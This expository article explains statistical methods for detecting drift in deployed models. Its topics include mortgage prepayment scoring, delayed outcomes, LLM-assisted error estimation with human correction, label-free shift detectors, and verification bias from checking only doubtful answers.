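When interest rates fall, more mortgage borrowers repay early, which makes a model's predicted probabilities too low even if it still ranks the borrowers correctly. Lenders often need to distinguish this from a weaker link between scores and repayment. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, separates the two with the same slope and shift. A general rise in early repayment changes the shift, while a weaker link lowers the slope. To test the slope alone, Xu takes the number of early repayments each month as given and looks only at which loans were repaid. Suppose exactly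 one of two borrowers repays early, and their stated log-odds differ by 1. The chance that it was the one with the higher score is 73% if the slope is 1 and 62% if it is 0.5. The shift doesn't affect these percentages because it multiplies both borrowers' odds by the same factor.

Xu applied this to US mortgages from January 2016 to August 2025, testing 20,000 loans each month. One model was frozen in 2015 and another was retrained with new data every January. An alarm for the overall level went off for both models in January 2018. A separate alarm showed that the slope had fallen for the frozen model in April 2018 and had risen for the retrained one in August 2019.

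The alarm rule for the slope guarantees only that false alarms come at least 20 months apart on average. In simulations with a constant slope, however, at most about 4% of runs raised a false alarm in the whole period. The actual alarms came from real data, so nobody knows when the true changes happened or how late the alarms were.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Outcomes take several days to arrive for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for clinical predictions, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026).

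If the delay in learning outcomes is unrelated to both the forecast and the outcome, it only makes the alarm late. Prati and de Faria (2026) point out in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* that the cases with known outcomes are then still representative, just older. In an example from *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the share of a model's positive predictions that were right fell from 78% to below 70%. A detector raised an alarm soon after the decline began when outcomes were known immediately, but raised none when they arrived a month late. However, the simulation covered only about 33 days, so hardly any of the delayed outcomes had arrived by the end.

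Delays do more harm when bad outcomes arrive first. Suppose 5% of 1,000 borrowers will eventually default. After six months, 10 have defaulted and nobody has finished repaying, so every loan with a known outcome is a default. An analyst who used only those loans would conclude that the lender's model was far too optimistic. Counting defaults among all 1,000 loans at the same age avoids this error. The same problem can arise with language models if users complain about wrong answers within hours but don't respond to right ones.

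Dubey and Huo show that their alarm for a fixed system keeps its guarantee when outcomes arrive late, provided the delay is unrelated to whether the answer set missed the correct answer. The operator sets the stakes before each batch of outcomes arrives. In simulations with seven patterns of delay, the alarm went off falsely in about 2% of streams, below the permitted 5%. If the operator decides in advance not to check a query, that query's stake is zero and the capital doesn't change.

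### Using a second model to mark the answers

When human checks are scarce, a second language model can mark the remaining answers. Its marks will contain errors, but a small sample marked by people can correct for them. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the error rate as follows:

error rate = A + (B − C)

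A is the second model's estimate of the error rate on the unchecked answers. B is the error rate people found on the checked answers, and C is the second model's estimate for those same answers.

Suppose the second model marks 20% of 1,500 unchecked answers as wrong. On 100 answers that people have checked, people mark 26% as wrong and the second model marks 18%. The estimated share of wrong answers among the unchecked ones is then 20 + (26 − 18), or 28%. If the checked answers are a random sample, this estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, because the correction offsets the model's average error.

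A good second model makes the estimate more precise. With the 100 human marks alone, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points. If the second model agrees with people on 90 of the 100 checked answers, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 3.2 points.

The alarm uses the average error rate since monitoring began. It goes off when a lower confidence bound on that average exceeds an upper confidence bound on the original error rate by more than a set tolerance. The lower bound remains valid no matter how often the operator checks it.

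The question-answering test used Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, as the deployed model. At each step, people marked one answer and only the second model marked another 15. Zhang and colleagues introduced harder questions from step 200, and the true average error passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using human marks alone. The average alarm time depended on the second model and on whether the method adjusted the weight of that model's marks based on their recent usefulness.

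| Second model | Alarm step, fixed weight | Alarm step, adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

GPT-4.1 cut the delay after step 280 by about a third, from 250 steps to 170. The weakest model cut it by only about 20 steps. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) cites a theoretical result that the correction saves at most half the human marks if the second model is no more accurate than the model it marks.

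These delays would also be longer if Zhang and colleagues allowed less than their default 25% chance of a false alarm. A long good record would delay the alarm too, because the test uses the average error rate since the start. When the error rate rose once at step 200 and stayed at the higher level, the average took 80 steps to pass the alarm limit. It would have taken 800 steps if the rise had come at step 2,000.

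The method tracks error, not calibration. If a model's error rate rises from 20% to 30% and its average confidence falls from 80% to 70%, the alarm may go off even though the model is still calibrated on average. If its average confidence instead rises to 95% while the error rate stays at 20%, the alarm does not go off even though the model has become overconfident.

The same correction should work for calibration if the operator replaces the error rate with the gap between confidence and correctness. An answer with 90% confidence would count as 0.9 if it is wrong and −0.1 if it is right, so the average would be zero for a calibrated model. Overconfidence in one subject could still cancel out underconfidence in another.

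### Alarms that need no outcomes

An operator can also monitor the questions and the model's answers without checking whether the answers are right. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors that do this on language models that choose from a list of options, for example to sort news articles by topic. Each stream had 200 ordinary items followed by 200 more, some or all of which came from changed conditions.

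When the subject changed completely, a detector that measured how far the inputs were from familiar ones detected the change in 97% to 98% of streams, within about 12 items. When only the proportions of the topics changed, that detector and the ones based on the model's confidence each detected the change in at most 1% of streams, because each article still resembled familiar ones and the model's confidence stayed the same.

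A chi-squared test compares how often the model predicted each topic in the last 50 items with the usual frequencies. If four topics are usually equally common and the last 50 predictions split 30, 10, 6 and 4, the statistic is 34, far above the 7.8 needed for significance in a single test. The test detected the change in 95% of the streams for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 99% for one with 4 billion, after about 36 items. When only half of the later items came from the changed conditions, it detected the change in 80% and 86%. Its false-alarm rates were 6% and 10%, above the intended 5%.

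A change in proportions should make calibrated probabilities wrong, as the arithmetic of label shift shows, so this alarm is a good reason to check calibration, but it doesn't show that calibration has got worse. In these tests, the models' accuracy on the shifted news articles was similar to or higher than their accuracy on the ordinary mix of tasks.

Some tools go further and estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. If the average confidence is 85%, they report an accuracy of about 85%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* objects that this assumes the model is still calibrated, which may not be true after a shift. If accuracy falls to 70% and confidence stays the same, the estimate remains 85%. In an image test by Zhang and colleagues, the true error rate passed the limit at step 600. A monitor of this general type never raised an alarm, while the version with corrected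 marks raised one at about step 760.

Detectors of this kind cannot pick up a change that affects only which answers are correct, as when a footballer changes clubs after a model's training.

### Checking only the doubtful answers

Human checkers are expensive, so operators often send them only the answers most likely to be wrong. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies such systems. In one, a language model classifies news articles as left, centre or right and states the probability that it is correct. The system uses this probability to help choose which articles a person checks. Selective checking saves labour but determines which outcomes are available for testing calibration.

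*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces this problem to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on verification bias in medical testing, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease. Doctors usually choose patients who seem likely to have the disease, so the results can misrepresent how accurate a cheaper test is for everyone else.

Suppose a calibrated model gives 600 answers with 90% confidence and 400 with 60%, and people check only the 400. About 240 of those are right, as expected. An analyst who compares this 60% accuracy with the model's 78% average confidence over all 1,000 answers will wrongly conclude that the model is overconfident by 18 points. Comparing it with the confidence of the checked answers avoids this mistake. But if the accuracy of the other 600 answers later falls from 90% to 75%, the checks won't detect the drop. Those are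 the answers people are most likely to use without checking.

The bias is harder to remove when the choice of which answers to check depends on something that predicts errors better than the stated confidence does. Of the 600 answers with 90% confidence, 540 are right and 60 are wrong. Suppose users complain about 40 of the wrong answers and 20 of the right ones, and people check only those 60. A third of the checked answers will be right, so the model will look overconfident by 57 percentage points although it is perfectly calibrated. If users later start to complain more readily about wrong answers, even a test for change could raise a false alarm.

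Checking a random sample of all the answers prevents both problems. The operator can still check doubtful answers more often, as long as every answer has a known chance of selection. If the operator checks all 400 doubtful answers and a random 5% of the confident ones, each of the 30 confident answers in the sample counts 20 times in the overall average. Those 30 are also nearly enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 75%, which takes about 33 independent outcomes.

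Other methods choose the sample as they go. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses a language model's judgements to decide which items people should check, and the estimate stays valid no matter when the analyst stops.

Answers that seem safe can contain most of the harmful errors. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines AI labels in economic research, where people commonly check only the records that the AI flagged. In one example with job postings, about 91% of the bias came from records that the AI wrongly left unflagged. There were about 22 of these for every record it flagged by mistake, so checking more of the flagged records would have done little to correct the result.
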